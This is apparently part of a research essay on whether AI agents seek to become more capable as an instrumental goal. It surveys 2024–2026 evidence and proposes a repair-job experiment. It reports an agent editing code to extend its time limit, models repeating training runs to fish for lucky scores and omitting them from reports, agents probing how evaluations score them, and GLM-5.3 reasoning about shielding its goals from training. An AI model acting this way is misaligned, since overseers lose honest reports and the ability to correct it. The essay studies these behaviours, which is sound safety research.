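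Abilities of this kind are improving quickly and getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR. Models have also become better at learning from practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to get substantially better at a board game over ten playthroughs. An agent that can learn from a few attempts while it works gives up little to improve.

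Developers already give AI systems some of the work of building other AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out Luna's post-training from a fairly vague prompt. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Anthropic also said that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

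Even when a vague prompt lets the agent choose the method, a person still supplies the aim. Sol's work on Luna therefore shows that a model can help build another model when someone asks it to. If developers keep asking, AI systems could improve quickly even if none of them sought improvement for itself, much as Drexler expected.

### What agents have sought without being asked

In 2024, the company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When an experiment ran over its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. This is a small example of resource-seeking that nobody had asked for. But the extra time would have helped only with the experiment it was running. Making its code faster, the kind of efficiency gain Omohundro expected agents to look for, could have helped with later experiments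 too.

When both of the original models in Epoch AI's test struggled to make progress, they also repeated nearly identical training runs, without being asked, so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They leave open whether the models were deliberately cheating or partly confused.

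The models used computing time to raise their scores when they could have used it to look for a better technique. In August 2026, METR similarly reported that agents had tried to learn how an evaluation scored them. This behaviour is unprompted, but it's aimed at a better score on one test, which an agent can get without becoming better at the work.

tailcalled argued that general skills develop around subtasks that many tasks share, and almost every reinforcement learning task has some way of scoring the result. Training on varied tasks could therefore make a model generally good at working out what earns a high score. It might learn this even faster than it learned the tasks themselves, if the scoring methods had more in common than the tasks did.

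Something like this may explain a finding from the safety organization Apollo Research. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about its own training. For example, it considers that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future situations. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the tests in which it occurred didn't mention training or future models.

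Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep its goals and act on them later. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seems to believe that its developers want the goals it is protecting. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate thinking about how to earn reward.

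This is the best unprompted evidence so far that a trained model can take into account effects beyond its current task. It fits Salib's argument better than Omohundro's, because the model's reasoning is about how changes to itself would affect its later behaviour. A model that reasoned this way might also practise a skill so that training would strengthen it. But the examples Højmark and Newman describe are about keeping good behaviour, not seeking more ability. They also describe the reasoning as occasional, and a model's written reasoning may not determine its action.

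No agent in these cases clearly accepts worse results now to become more capable later. The repair program, by contrast, does this when it spends ten days studying. Current agents may have had few opportunities to do so, since most tests end after a single task and don't count what the agent learns along the way toward the score.

### How long the goals last

An agent has a use for later capability only if its objective extends far enough into the future. A language model usually gets its task from a prompt and stops working on it when the conversation ends. Its weights don't change between conversations, so it loses whatever it learned unless its harness saves notes or code. Without these, it has nothing to gain from learning more than the current task requires.

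Developers are now giving agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A limited internal trial revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't captured, so the company paused access, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

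A model that works on one problem for days has a reason to write a tool on the first day if it can use the tool on later days. Longer tasks therefore make an agent more likely to have a reason to improve itself. But its objective may still end when it solves the problem, in which case it has no reason to make improvements that would help only after that.

Some critics think both the length and the source of these objectives matter. Fourie compares AI systems to the artefacts that Aristotle contrasted with living things. An oak grows and reproduces by its nature, but a bed is for sleeping in only because people made it for that. Similarly, an AI system gets its ends from training, the company that deploys it and its users, and those ends may conflict.

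Fourie doesn't rule out instrumental goals in such a system. If someone gives a system a long-term end, it needs certain means to achieve it. The repair program's developers chose its objective, but on a hundred-day contract it has as much reason to study as if it had chosen the objective itself. Conflicting ends are a bigger difficulty. If a user wants one fault fixed by noon and the firm wants fewer faults next year, whether the program has reason to study depends on whose aim it puts first.

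### The objection from plural values

Heylighen argues that the instrumental convergence thesis wrongly assumes that one final goal determines everything an intelligent agent does. Living things instead evolved many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, thirst and a dislike of bitter food. These mechanisms respond to different situations and often conflict, which prevents any one of them from leading the organism to extremes.

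According to Heylighen, language models have no drive of their own to survive or grow. They learn a mixture of human values from text and choose each step because it seems plausible in context. If someone asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, a model will suggest ordinary machinery and materials. It won't suggest using people as raw material, even if that would produce more paperclips, because nothing it learned makes this a plausible next step.

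Heylighen adds that every agent needs such filters. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than any computer could examine. Real situations have even more possibilities. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, floods, termites, software bugs and endless other problems. Heylighen concludes that strictly maximizing a single goal is physically impossible and can't lead an agent to acquire unlimited power.

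The calculation rules out an exhaustive search, but a bounded agent doesn't search exhaustively. The repair program only has to compare 60 expected repairs with 67.5. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb make such problems manageable, and "learn the job before you start" is a common one. Like Thorstad's objections, the point about endless obstacles is a good objection to predictions of unlimited power-seeking, but not to a prediction of ten days of study.

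An agent with many values still has a reason to become more capable. People have many conflicting values and still go to school, partly because education helps with so many of them. Human writing is full of advice to practise, prepare and buy better tools, so a model that learned to continue such writing might study before a long job because studying seemed normal. It would have the habit because training selected for it, without having worked out that study was worthwhile.

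Heylighen's account also fits text prediction better than it fits later training. Reinforcement learning rewards steps that lead to high scores, whether or not they resemble what a sensible person would write. Sol searched for lucky training runs and left them out of the report, although most published research recommends neither. Heylighen recognizes reward hacking as a problem, so the two views are close on this point. As developers rely more on rewarding results, learned human values may have less influence on which steps a model takes.

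Like Benthall, Heylighen doubts that self-improvement could go far without new observations and experiments. This affects which improvements an agent should seek, but the repair program already gets information that is new to it from the firm's old fault reports.

The remaining part of the objection matters for predicting behaviour. An agent with a single goal would make the same choice whenever the expected results were the same. If Heylighen is right, a language model might study when its instructions resembled a training course and start work immediately when they resembled an emergency, even if the expected results were identical, and experimenters can test for this.

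### A decisive experiment

The best test would give an agent an ordinary job and let it improve itself, without drawing attention to that option. Suppose an agent has to repair simulated computers, and its instructions mention only repairs. It fixes 60 percent of faults without study. Its files include two courses. A three-day course on printers raises its success rate to 75 percent for printer faults only, and a ten-day general course raises it to 75 percent for all faults. The agent can't make repairs while taking a course.

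Experimenters would then vary four things: how long the job lasts, how uncertain the agent is about which faults will come, how long the general course takes, and how likely the course is to change the agent's goal. The last could be a real feature of the simulation. The general course might rewrite the agent's instructions, with a known chance of replacing repairs with some unrelated task. The expected numbers of repairs would be as follows, if the ten kinds of fault are equally common:

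| Situation | Start work | Printer course | General course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, ten kinds of fault | 60 | 59.7 | 67.5 |
| 100 days, printer faults only | 60 | 72.8 | 67.5 |
| 40 days, ten kinds of fault | 24 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| 100 days, ten kinds, general course takes 25 days | 60 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| 100 days, ten kinds, 20 percent chance of losing the goal | 60 | 59.7 | 54 |

An agent that pursued capability as an instrumental goal would take the general course in the first situation and the printer course in the second, and would start work in the other three. An agent with a fixed habit of studying would take a course even on the forty-day job. An agent that studied in both the first and last situations would be seeking capability without giving enough weight to keeping its goal, contrary to what Salib predicts. Some versions of the experiment should use larger margins, because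 an agent might reasonably ignore a difference of two or three repairs.

An agent that never studied might not want to improve, or it might not have realized that studying would help. To tell these apart, experimenters could ask a separate copy of the model which option would lead to the most repairs. If the copy answered correctly but the agent chose a different option, the agent would have the knowledge but lack the motive.

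A similar choice would test whether agents value speeding up their own improvement. Suppose an agent had to take a four-day course for each new kind of machine, and a six-day course on how to study would cut each of those courses to two days. The study course would save two days per kind of machine, so the agent should take it only if it expected more than three new kinds. HyperAgents kept no changes to its improver, but nobody varied how many rounds it had left.

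The experiment should also vary training, since otherwise it couldn't show where the behaviour came from. Experimenters could train copies of one model, some on single-day jobs, some on long jobs and some on a mixture, then test every copy in all five situations. If the copies trained on long jobs also studied on short ones, training had probably given them a habit. If the copies trained on single-day jobs studied only when it was worthwhile, they would have worked out when to study from the situation, perhaps using what they had learned from human text.

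Each situation would need many runs and several wordings. With 200 independent runs of each, a difference of 15 percentage points in how often agents studied would be at least three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the choice depended more on the wording than on the number of days, that would support Heylighen. Some wordings should call the courses "self-improvement" and others "documentation", to show whether a model was acting out a story about AI.

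A model might still recognize the experiment as a test and change its behavior. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about training when nothing in its task mentions it, so leaving out the word "test" wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Developers could partly check for this by examining records of real jobs that last days. The amount of work remaining varies naturally in those jobs, and agents can often choose between finishing the next item and writing a tool that would make the rest easier.
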